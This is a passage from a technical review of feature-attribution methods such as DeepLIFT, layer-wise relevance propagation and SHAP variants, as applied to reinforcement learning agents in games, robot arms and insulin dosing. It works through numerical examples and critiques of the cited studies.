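The Rescale rule can still give no credit to a feature that matters. Suppose an agent's preference for firing equals $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ measures how well the target is lined up and $x_2$ measures how much ammunition is left. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to $x_1$, as integrated gradients does, even though the preference would be zero without ammunition.

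A network can compute this minimum as $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The ReLU receives $+3$ from $x_2$ and $-1$ from $x_1$, and outputs 2. The Rescale rule applies one multiplier, $2/2 = 1$, to both parts. RevealCancel treats them separately. It measures the effect of the positive part once on its own and once after the negative part is in place, and averages the two:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12\big[(3 - 0) + (2 - 0)\big] = 2.5, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac12\big[(0 - 0) + (2 - 3)\big] = -0.5.$$

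The ammunition then contributes $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and the alignment $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$. These are the Shapley values from the previous section. RevealCancel takes this average separately inside each unit, so in a deep network it only approximates the Shapley values of the input features.

In the digit test, Shrikumar and colleagues tried to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, chosen by the difference between each pixel's scores for the two digits. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel shifted the classifier towards the new digit more than erasing those chosen with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or the Rescale rule. In the DNA test, RevealCancel worked best when applied only to the dense layer, with the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers, because RevealCancel can assign importance to weak inputs of units that never fired.

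A standard deep Q-network also has convolutional layers followed by dense ones, so the same mixture is a reasonable first choice, although neither test involved an agent. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, which many agents use.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target output itself instead of a difference. Each unit $j$ in a layer has an amount of relevance $R_j$, which it divides among the units $i$ that feed it:

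$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

In the simplest LRP rule, $q_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times its weight to unit $j$. Total relevance stays constant from layer to layer unless biases absorb some of it. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), the practical difference is that LRP computes relevances directly at every layer, whereas DeepLIFT carries multipliers back.

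For ReLU networks, the simplest rule in layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as the gradient times the input, up to a scaling factor and small changes for numerical stability. It therefore has an implicit baseline of zero and the same saturation problem as the gradient. In the saturation example at $x = 2$, the bias produces the whole output and $x$ gets a score of zero.

Other rules divide relevance differently between positive and negative contributions. For a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$, the $\alpha\beta$-rule splits $\alpha R_j$ among the positive contributions and $-\beta R_j$ among the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. If a unit with relevance 6 receives 8 from the ball and −2 from the paddle, the rule assigns $6\alpha$ to the ball and $-6\beta$ to the paddle.

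| Rule | Ball | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule | 8 | −2 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 6 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 12 | −6 |

Every row sums to 6. The second rule is popular for images but removes the evidence against an action, as the final ReLU in Grad-CAM does. It is also better suited to inputs that are never negative, such as pixels, than to joint angles or velocities, which can be negative.

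Maps from these rules can still cover much of a game frame, because every unit with a positive contribution receives a share of the relevance. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an earlier paper by Huber and colleagues, adapts LRP to deep Q-networks that play Atari games. According to Hickling and colleagues, the adaptation is meant to highlight only the important features. In the convolutional layers, each unit passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most. If three inputs contribute 5, 4 and 1 to a unit with relevance 10, the ordinary rule assigns them relevance of 5, 4 and 1, while the selective rule assigns them 10, 0 and 0.

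This makes the map easier to read, but it drops the second input from that unit's explanation even though that input supplied 40% of the activation. If the second input's contribution rose from 4 to 5.1 in the next frame, it would receive all of the unit's relevance. A dark area in such a map therefore means only that other inputs contributed more, and the agent may still have used it.

### DeepSHAP and the agent's own episodes

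DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against many baselines, called the background set, and averages the scores. The scores add up to the target output minus its mean over the background set, and they approximate Shapley values, assuming the features are independent. For an agent, the obvious background set is a sample of states from its own episodes. This avoids using black frames or impossible measurements as baselines, but the background set changes with the policy.

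The paddle agent shows how much this can matter. Its preference for moving right is $2(b - p)$, with the ball at $b = 0.8$ and the paddle at $p = 0.5$. Suppose the paddle spent most of its time on the left early in training, so the average state was $(0.5, 0.2)$. After training, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

| Background set | Mean preference | Ball | Paddle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early episodes | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
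| Late episodes | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The network and the state are the same in both rows, yet the paddle's score changes from −0.6 to zero. Someone who refreshed the background set during training could mistake this for a change in what the agent had learned. Using fixed baseline states, as recommended for integrated gradients, prevents this mistake, but after enough training the agent may no longer visit those states. For a single explanation, baselines from late episodes are better if the question is why this state differs from the agent's normal situation. But a successful agent's episodes may contain hardly any near-failures, so some may need to be added from elsewhere. Successive frames also make a poor background set, because 100 of them are close to one baseline repeated 100 times.

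In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) applied DeepSHAP and input times gradient to an agent that schedules jobs in a flow production, where each job passes through a series of stages. They note that DeepSHAP depends on the background set and cite evidence that its scores become more stable as the set grows. Input times gradient needs no background set and only one backward pass, but it implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

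Input times gradient and DeepSHAP can disagree even for a linear agent. Suppose an agent's score for starting a job rises by 3 for every hour the job has waited, and the average wait is 4 hours. For a job that has waited 4 hours, input times gradient attributes 12 to the wait and DeepSHAP attributes zero. For a job that has just arrived, input times gradient attributes zero and DeepSHAP attributes −12. A planner who wants to know why the new job was passed over needs the DeepSHAP attribution, which shows how much its below-average wait lowered its score.

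Fischer and colleagues criticize explanation methods for being unfalsifiable and for offering simple links between input and output instead of causes. They propose first writing hypotheses in plain language, based on knowledge of the factory, the agent's reward function and statistics of the data, and then checking the attribution scores against them. Stating expectations in advance makes it harder to invent an explanation to fit whatever scores appear. But a reward function describes what the designers wanted the agent to learn. If the scores contradict a hypothesis, either the agent learned something else or the attribution method is wrong, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

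### Following attribution through training

Most studies look at a few frames from a trained agent. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead measured how LRP scores shift between objects as agents learn. They call the result attention, although their networks need no attention layers.

Their method works in two passes. The first passes relevance from the output to the last hidden layer, which has 512 units in the Atari agents, and keeps the smallest set $S$ of units that holds at least 90% of it. The second traces each of these units back to the input. The score of an object $o$ is the average over a set of inputs $X$:

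$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x),$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ and $R^{(k)}_p$ the share of pixel $p$ in that unit. The team used the same 50 labelled inputs throughout training, drawn from the play of ten untrained and ten trained agents. Any change in the scores therefore comes from the network's weights. Repeating the Breakout analysis with newly collected inputs gave similar final profiles, though the amounts for the Q-learning agents differed at some points in training.

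The Atari experiment compared four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents per algorithm and game: A2C, PPO, a deep Q-network (DQN) and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of returns. In Breakout, relevance first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' results improved much. The algorithms then diverged, and the bricks ended with about 60% of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% in A2C and PPO.

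Part of this gap could come from the outputs rather than the agents' play, since a Q-value predicts return, which depends on the remaining bricks. Beylier and colleagues therefore changed the colour of the bricks. The Q-learning agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Because the team altered both high-scoring and low-scoring objects, this is good evidence that the scores reflected a real weakness.

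They also found a likely cause in the size of the replay buffer, which stores the past experience that Q-learning agents repeatedly train on. Enlarging the buffer from 100 or 1,000 transitions to 100,000 or more raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and the DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each result is an average over only three agents.

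In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. The separation statistic ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

A second experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball earned rewards, and in another both did. Attribution differed sharply between the variants, and in 100 controlled trials per agent, the agents most often played the ball with the higher attribution score. In the first variant, the unrewarded ball still received some relevance, which Beylier and colleagues interpret as misallocated attention. Alternatively, the agent may have used the unrewarded ball to help locate the rewarded one. Both balls start from the middle with the same horizontal direction and opposite vertical directions, so at first the position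 of one can be inferred from the other. This would not explain why agents sometimes played the unrewarded ball.

The third experiment used a simulated arm with 26 muscles that presses one of four buttons according to a colour on a display. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on proprioception, the sense of the arm's position and movement, than on vision. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm gave the buttons significantly more relevance. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted to fixed positions. However, the second group barely learned the task, averaging −4.5 against the first group's 76.4, so the comparison confounds button movement with a large difference in skill. Moving the buttons for agents trained on fixed ones would test the claim directly.

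The team chose LRP because it placed the most relevance on objects, while plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy inputs and blur maps placed more than 60% on the background in the custom Pong games. Placing more relevance on objects is not evidence of accuracy, for the same reasons as with SARFA and Grad-CAM. It is more reassuring that all three alternatives reproduced the early shift in Breakout and the Q-learning agents' reliance on bricks.

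### Attribution as a training signal

Attribution might help to prevent an agent's dependence on the wrong features as well as detect it. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine et al., 2022) adds two terms to the training of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that encourages varied behaviour. Both terms use a mask $M$ that keeps the pixels with the highest attribution scores for $Q(s,a)$, computed by guided backpropagation, and sets the others to zero.

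The first term penalizes the critic if erasing the other pixels changes its estimate:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\big)^2\big].$$

For the second, the team blended the frame with an unrelated photograph and trained the network to predict the original frame's mask from the blended image. This pushes the early layers to preserve the information that mattered for the Q-value, whatever the background.

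The agents trained for 500,000 steps on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with a fixed background. Videos replaced the background in the easy test, and also the floor and shadows in the hard test. The table gives average rewards from the team's ablation study.

| Training method | Original scene | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
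| SAC with the first term | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with the second term | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SAC with both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Each term alone roughly tripled the reward in the hard test, and the two together raised it sixfold. The best competing method in the main comparison averaged 468 on that test. The first term also has a useful side effect: it trains the critic on masked frames, which makes them less out of distribution.

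The results show that the masks helped, but they don't establish that the masks marked the pixels behind each decision. Bertoin and colleagues did not test a mask that ignores the Q-value, such as one that marks whatever moves. Because guided backpropagation distinguishes poorly between classes, its masks may have helped mainly by separating the figure from the background. Bertoin and colleagues themselves say that such maps depend on a human idea of what a visual policy should look at.

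Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used DeepLIFT to prepare a small robot car for real roads without any real images. They chose it over Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and over integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP because those methods need more computation at each training step. They also cited its resistance to saturated gradients. These reasons are based on how the methods are designed, since the experiments did not test any of the alternatives.

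Their method, XFD, begins with a teacher, a SAC policy already trained on randomly varied scenes. DeepLIFT computes each pixel's contribution to the teacher's left and right wheel commands. The team adds the absolute values over colours and wheels and scales the result to a map $A$ between 0 and 1. A Fourier transform then splits the image into amplitudes, which mostly carry texture and lighting, and phases, which mostly carry shapes. Altering only the amplitudes gives a changed image $I^F$, and the new agent, the student, trains on the blend

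$$\tilde I = I + (1 - A)\odot(I^F - I).$$

A pixel with a score of 0.9 receives a tenth of the change, while one with a score of zero receives all of it. Dropping the signs is harmless here, because a lane marking should be preserved whether it raises or lowers a wheel's speed. The baseline matters more, but the paper describes it only as a reference activation.

Additional loss terms keep the student's actions and DeepLIFT maps close to the teacher's during training. All policies trained on one simulated track and then drove on two physical tracks, with ten runs per task on each track. The table gives the average distance driven before a run ended.

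| Task | Plain SAC | Teacher | XFD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 1.07 | 3.49 | 9.95 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 1.20 | 2.81 | 9.86 |

The student's advantage in simulation was much smaller, about 11% over the teacher in lane following and 16% in obstacle avoidance. The large gain on real tracks is impressive, but it comes from the whole method, not DeepLIFT alone. Measuring DeepLIFT's contribution would require training a student with the same Fourier changes but a uniform or random map in place of $A$.

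Yao and colleagues also present the student's attribution maps as an explanation for its success. The maps concentrate on lane markings and obstacles in both simulated and real images. Yao and colleagues caution that a plausible map does not guarantee good control. Training also penalized the student for maps that differed from the teacher's, so the concentrated maps partly result from that penalty and are weak independent evidence of how the student drives.

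## Robotic manipulation: continuous actions and mixed sensors

Yao and colleagues' robot car has two outputs, a command for each wheel, and they explained both at once by adding the absolute attribution scores. A robot arm is harder to explain this way. Its policy may output seven torques (turning forces) at once instead of selecting one action, and the same torque can move the hand much further at one joint than at another.

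The sign of each output also indicates direction. A torque of −3 is as strong a command as +3, but it turns the joint the other way. A feature that raises the torque from −3 to −1 gets a score of +2, even though it weakens the command.

The inputs may include camera pixels, joint angles in radians and forces in newtons, so their gradients are not comparable. Suppose a torque rises by 2 for every radian of a joint angle. If the programmer switches to degrees, the gradient falls to 0.035, although the arm behaves the same. Multiplying the gradient by the input's distance from a baseline removes the dependence on units. With a baseline of zero, an angle of 0.5 radians contributes 1 in either unit. But zero is an arbitrary baseline for a joint angle, because it depends on where the manufacturer put the zero mark.

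### A crane with four numerical inputs

*Attribution-based Salience Method towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Mase and Egi, 2020) extended attribution from game images to sensor readings by applying KernelSHAP to a deep Q-network that controls a crane. The crane's trolley carries a load on a wire along a rail, and the agent has to deliver the load quickly without leaving it swinging. The agent's inputs are the distance travelled, the trolley's speed, the angle of the wire and the speed of the swing. At each step, the agent either accelerates the trolley towards 0.73 m/s or brakes.

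In one approach, researchers added a layer that outputs the selected action and explained that output instead of a Q-value. An input that raises both actions' Q-values equally then gets no credit. Gradient methods could not use this target because the output is constant except where the selected action changes.

They ran the explanation with three different background states.

| Background state | Inputs with the highest scores |
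|---|---|
| Start of the journey | Speed at first, then the wire's angle, then distance near the goal |
| Middle of the journey | Distance for about 5 seconds, other inputs at around 8 seconds, distance again at the end |
| Goal | Distance at first, then speed near the goal |

In every row, distance scores highest when the trolley is far from the background position. One would expect this whatever the agent had learned, because an input that equals its background value scores zero. Wang, Mase and Egi preferred the start position as the background because its results matched the three phases in which experts drive a crane. Choosing a background for its match with expert practice makes the explanation easier to accept, but it could hide a strategy that no expert uses.

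They also inferred from the scores that the agent corrects the load's swing while travelling, whereas a human operator stops near the goal and then steadies the load. The agent's actions are more direct evidence of this, since it briefly brakes and accelerates while moving at high speed.

### Weighting torques by their effect on the hand

*Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) studied robot arms whose policies take a camera image and joint readings and output several torques. Convolutional layers reduce the image to a set of positions in it, called feature points. Dense layers then combine these points with the joint readings to produce the torques. The policies were trained with guided policy search, which first computes good trajectories by optimization and then trains the network to reproduce them.

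To combine the explanations of all the torques, Kim and Choi weighted each one by its influence on the end-effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. They applied the torque $\tau_j$ of each joint separately in a model of the arm and calculated how far the end-effector would move, $\Delta p_{t,j}$. The weight is

$$\alpha_j \propto \frac{\Delta p_{t,j}}{\tau_j}.$$

An input's final score is the weighted sum of its scores for the individual torques, with weights $\alpha_j$. If no model of the arm is available, every weight is 1.

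For example, suppose a shoulder torque of 2 moves the hand 6 mm and a wrist torque of 4 moves it 2 mm, so the weights are 3 and 0.5 mm per unit of torque. If the shoulder torque depends only on the camera and the wrist torque only on the joint readings, the camera gets 2 out of 6, or a third, of the unweighted credit. With the weights, it gets $2 \times 3 = 6$ out of 8, or 75%.

The weighted scores therefore add up to a distance moved by the hand, which is more useful than a sum of torques. But the total ignores direction. If the shoulder lifts the hand by 6 mm and the elbow lowers it by 6 mm, the hand stays where it is, but the scores still add up to 12 mm. Explaining the hand's movement along one chosen direction would avoid this. Kim and Choi also did not compare results with and without the weights, so it is unclear how much the weights changed their findings.

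### Relevance rules for negative values

Kim and Choi used three attribution methods. Deep Taylor decomposition and relative attributing propagation both pass relevance backward layer by layer, while the third, guided backpropagation, passes back a modified gradient, which they multiplied by the input. For deep Taylor decomposition they used the $z^+$-rule. If unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, the rule divides $j$'s relevance in proportion to

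$$z_{ij}^+ = x_i\max(w_{ij},0).$$

The rule assumes that inputs and outputs are positive, and both assumptions fail for a robot arm.

With negative outputs, relevance can cancel. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 1 and weights of +2 and −2 to two joints. It produces torques of +2 and −2, and its relevance for the two joints adds up to zero, even though it drives both of them. Kim and Choi therefore take the absolute value of a negative torque and divide it among the units that made it negative. With $z_{ij}^- = x_i\min(w_{ij},0)$, and leaving out biases, unit $i$ receives from joint $j$

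$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}\,\tau_j & \text{if }\tau_j>0,\\[2ex]\dfrac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\,|\tau_j| & \text{if }\tau_j<0.\end{cases}$$

The hidden unit in the example now receives 2 from each joint, or 4 in total.

Negative inputs cause a different error. Suppose a hidden unit receives a joint angle of −0.5 with weight −2 and a velocity of 1 with weight 1. Both contribute +1, but the ordinary rule ignores negative weights and gives all the relevance to the velocity. If the weights were instead 2 and 1.1, the contributions would be −1 and 1.1, and the rule would divide each by their sum, 0.1. The velocity would get 11 times the unit's relevance and the angle −10 times.

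The altered rule flips the signs of a negative input and its weights, which leaves their product unchanged. In effect, it keeps every product $x_iw_{ij}$ that is positive and sets the others to zero:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{\max(x_iw_{ij},0)}{\sum_{k}\max(x_kw_{kj},0)}\,R_j .$$

(Kim and Choi write this with separate terms for positive and negative inputs, and omit the factor $R_j$, presumably by mistake.) The angle gets half the relevance in the first example and none in the second.

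With these changes, researchers can compare how much each sensor contributes, but the scores no longer include direction. They do not show whether the camera input shifted a joint's movement forward or backward, or which sensor's input reduced a movement.

### How credit moves between sensors

Kim and Choi tested three tasks in simulation and one on a Baxter, a two-armed research robot. They trained each simulated policy under four conditions, which varied the position of the target or the arm. The Baxter had to bring a block in its right hand to its left hand, and the policy received no joint readings from the left arm.

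| Task | Image share | Share of joint and hand readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a simulated two-joint arm | 20% | 80% |
| Inserting a peg with a simulated seven-joint arm | 60% | 40% |
| Opening a door with a simulated seven-joint arm | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching with Baxter | 35% | 65% |

A sensor's share of the relevance does not measure how much the robot needs that sensor. The image received about a third of the relevance, even though only the camera could show Baxter where its left hand was.

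The shares changed similarly in all four tasks. The image's share started high and then fell, while that of the joint positions rose steeply. Velocity's share was highest early on and dropped as the arm approached the target. Kim and Choi explain that the arm starts from similar joint positions whatever the target, so at first only the image shows where to go. Later, the joint positions are enough to identify the arm's trajectory.

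When they moved the target partway through a movement in another test, the joint positions' share of the attribution fell suddenly and recovered after several time steps, while the shares of the image and velocity rose. This fits their account of the camera's role. They also conclude that velocity guides large movements and position guides fine ones, but the evidence for velocity is weaker. All three methods multiply by the input in some form, so a velocity near zero gets a score near zero, however heavily the network weights it. An arm that slows down near its target and speeds up when the target moves would therefore produce the same curve.

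For the same reason, the agreement between the three methods is only moderate support. One could check the shares by freezing the camera image or a joint reading at different moments and measuring the change in torque, but Kim and Choi did not do this.

Kim and Choi's heatmaps often highlighted parts of the scene that seemed irrelevant, such as the top of the desk in the peg task. The problem was worst in the door task, but the robots still succeeded. Kim and Choi conclude that a policy can succeed without using the relevant parts of the image. However, the maps may also exaggerate the background. A feature point that never moves adds a constant amount to the torque, like a bias, but still receives relevance because the implicit baseline is zero. Using each point's average position as the baseline would give such points a score of zero.

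### Moving a lever with a real arm

*Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (Remman and Lekkas, 2021) has the same problem of overlapping sensors, but without a camera. It applies DeepSHAP to a policy that controls a small robot arm, which turns a lever to a chosen angle. The policy's 20 inputs are the joint angles and velocities, the position of the lever's base, the gripper's distance from that base, the lever's angle and the desired angle. Three of its four outputs are changes in joint angle. The fourth opens the gripper if it is zero or more and closes it if it is negative.

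The agent learned with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. Its reward was −1 at every step until the lever was within 0.025 radians (about 1.4°) of the desired angle. This sparse reward gives little guidance, so Remman and Lekkas used hindsight experience replay, which treats an angle the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. The agent trained for 1,500 episodes in a fast simulator and 300 in a more accurate one, and then controlled the real arm without further training.

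They recorded five episodes on the real arm, explained the first, and used the other four as the background set. The lever's current and desired angles scored highest, followed by the gripper's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever's base. The joint angles scored surprisingly low, given that the agent controlled those joints.

Remman and Lekkas suspect that the problem is SHAP's assumption that inputs are independent. The lever and the arm were screwed to the same wooden plate, so the joint angles determined the gripper's distance from the lever. The network could get the arm's position from either set of inputs, so low scores for the joint angles might correctly show that it mostly used the distances. The position of the lever's base never changed during the recordings, so DeepSHAP had to give it a score of zero regardless of how the network used it.

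Only the sign of the gripper output matters, so an input that raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9 gets a positive attribution score without changing what the gripper does.

Remman and Lekkas found it hard to say whether the plots should raise or lower trust in the agent. They might have learned more from the second episode, in which the arm pushed the lever too far and then grasped its base by mistake.

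### Direct and indirect effects

The follow-up paper, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021), addresses the dependence between inputs. The new policy has only eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the gripper's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever, and the lever's current and desired angles.

Both KernelSHAP and causal SHAP calculate Shapley values, but they fill in absent features differently. If $S$ is the set of features already revealed, with values $x_S^*$, KernelSHAP draws the rest from the background data as if they were independent of $S$. These marginal Shapley values capture only direct effects, which are changes in the output when one input changes and the others stay as they were. Causal SHAP instead uses

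$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S^*)\big].$$

The $do$ operator sets those features to the given values and lets the features that depend on them change. This adds indirect effects, in which one input changes the output by changing another input. For instance, bending the elbow also changes the gripper's distance from the lever.

Suppose a joint angle $q$ determines the distance $d$, with $d=q$, and the network takes both as inputs but outputs only $d$. Both inputs are 1 now and 0 on average.

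| Method | Score of joint angle | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 1 |
| Causal SHAP, joint angle causes distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal SHAP, distance causes joint angle | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, setting the joint angle alone raises the output to 1, so the two inputs share the credit even though the network never uses the joint angle. KernelSHAP is therefore better for finding which inputs the network uses, while causal SHAP is suited to finding what in the physical system led to the action. The last row shows that the user's assumption about which feature causes the other can determine the ranking.

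Remman and colleagues put the desired lever angle first in their causal order, then the joint angles, then the gripper's opening and distances, and finally the current lever angle. They recorded 15 episodes on the real arm and explained three moments from two of them, using the other 13 as background data.

| Moment | KernelSHAP | Causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the lever | Higher scores for the distances | Higher scores for the joint angles; lever angle slightly lower |
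| Grasping the lever | Lever angle highest | Lever angle lowest overall |
| Pulling the lever | Distances account for over half the total for three of the four actions | Joint angles generally above the distances |

Both methods gave the gripper's opening the lowest score for joint movements during the push. Their scores for the desired lever angle were also close at all three moments.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition, because an agent needs to know the position of the joints it controls. But they also attribute the joints' higher scores to their early place in the causal order, so the improvement comes partly from the order they assumed. The result for grasping is less intuitive, and they call it curious, since the lever's angle should matter a good deal to an arm about to grasp it.

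Their software also requires every feature to be placed in the causal order. It treated the joint angles as a cause of the gripper's opening, a link they doubt, and it had to include the desired lever angle, which they regard as causally unconnected to the other inputs. The desired angle is unconnected at a single instant, but over an episode it affects every later joint position through the agent's actions.

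### Vision-language-action policies

Since 2025, much of the work on robot attribution has moved to vision-language-action policies, which receive camera images and a written instruction, often together with joint readings. These policies learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so results from them are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents. Many output several consecutive movements at once, which makes it harder to choose a target output to attribute.

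Explaining the position of the hand can avoid the need to weight torques. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025), a study of a diffusion-based robot policy, applies Grad-CAM to the outputs for the end-effector's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. *STAR* (2026), a study of vision-language-action policies, averages the movements in a chunk into a vector $u$ and projects it onto its own direction, which is held fixed during the backward pass. This gives the gradient of the length $\lVert u\rVert$. A pixel that would steer the hand at right angles to its current movement therefore scores zero, even if it determines which of two cups the robot reaches. Opposite movements within a chunk also cancel in the average.

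A stronger test supports Kim and Choi's general finding that different sensors matter at different stages. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) divided 30 simulated tasks into phases and used Shapley values to measure how much each input in each phase contributed to whether the robot completed the task. They replaced an input with its average during one phase and ran the task again, so that the altered actions led to new images and joint readings.

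The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera mattered early and the joint and gripper readings later, as Kim and Choi's results would suggest. In another, the fixed camera became more important towards the end, so importance does not always shift from camera to joints. Replacing the inputs that Kim and Park's method ranked highest reduced success more than replacing those that most changed the immediate action (0.81 against 0.67 on their measure). They tested only one policy, in simulation, and defined each task's phases from a single successful run.

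A growing reliance on joint readings may be a fault rather than a sensible way to use both sensors. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), policies with both a camera and joint readings performed 15.8% worse than camera-only policies. To find out when performance suffered, the team ran a camera-only policy on an assembly task and replaced its actions for 10 time steps with those of the combined policy. The swap did little harm while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it clearly hurt performance when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together.

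Lu and colleagues argue that joint readings reduce the training error faster than images do, so the network learns too little from the camera. Policies trained with a smaller gradient for the joint readings around changes of movement performed better than the camera-only policies. Kim and Choi's training method could encourage the same reliance on joint readings, because it generated the trajectories from those readings alone, but their policies still responded to the image when the target moved.

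Joint readings can still be useful when a robot moves from one stage of a task to the next. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) tested a policy that receives a short history of joint readings by replacing that history with copies of the current reading. The policy's actions changed most near the boundaries between stages, possibly because the history indicates which stage the robot has reached.

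The written instruction is an input that the earlier arms did not have. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) multiplied attention weights by the content they carry to measure how much information each input passes to the part of the network that generates actions. They then kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach.

| Policy and setting | Instruction's share | Robot went for the named object | Robot went for the original object |
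|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 25.6–27.9% | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 18.5–23.4% | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 9.7% | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 13.5% | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Jiang and colleagues describe the instruction's share as relatively small. The table also shows that the share poorly predicts whether a model follows the instruction, since GR00T N1.7 followed the new instruction less often in simulation, where its share was higher. The words did have some effect, because replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate on the same group of simulated tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) similarly found that the instruction affects behaviour less when the image already makes the task clear.

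Newer work also qualifies Kim and Choi's observation that robots can succeed while their heatmaps cover irrelevant parts of the scene. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) masked image regions, measured how the predicted actions changed, and calculated the share of attribution that fell on task-irrelevant features. This share predicted how well policies generalized to changed conditions. Kim and Choi's robots worked in their training conditions, where a policy can succeed even if it relies on the top of a desk.

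## Blood-glucose control: delayed effects and clinical plausibility

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages organs over time, while too much can lead to coma or death. Rapid-acting insulin takes 90 to 120 minutes to reach its peak effect, whereas a robot arm moves almost as soon as its motors turn. An insulin controller therefore has to choose each dose before earlier doses have finished acting.

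In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained soft actor-critic agents on 30 simulated patients. A sensor measures glucose every five minutes. The agent receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 96 numbers in all, and outputs the size of the next dose. It has no record of meals and must infer them from the readings.

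The reward is a penalty that is smallest near 140 mg/dL and equal at 70 and 280, so a fall of 70 from that minimum is penalized as much as a rise of 140. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fox and colleagues used, a penalty four hours after a dose has 62% of the weight of an immediate one. The Q-value of a dose therefore depends largely on glucose levels that the agent has not yet observed.

### How doses, readings and meals share credit

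Past doses are inputs to the network, but the agent's policy also determines them. Suppose the agent gave three units an hour ago because glucose had reached 250 mg/dL. The network can infer how much insulin is still active from either the recorded dose or the reading that prompted it. Two agents could behave alike but have different attributions, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. Retraining can change the link between reading and dose, because a new policy may give a different dose for the same reading. Causal SHAP would pass some of the dose's credit back to the reading, but that would not show which of them the network used. If a perturbation method erased the three units, the input would still contain the later fall in glucose but not the dose that caused it.

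Meals also overlap with insulin doses, because people usually inject when they eat, in rough proportion to the carbohydrate (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023, *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*). Suppose each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 30 mg/dL, and a patient always takes one unit per 10 grams. The three forecasting formulas below then agree on every meal in the patient's records. The scores are for a meal of 60 grams with 6 units, against a baseline of no food and no insulin.

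| Forecast change in glucose | Carbohydrate | Insulin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × grams − 30 × units | +240 | −180 | +60 |
| 1 × grams | +60 | 0 | +60 |
| 10 × units | 0 | +60 | +60 |

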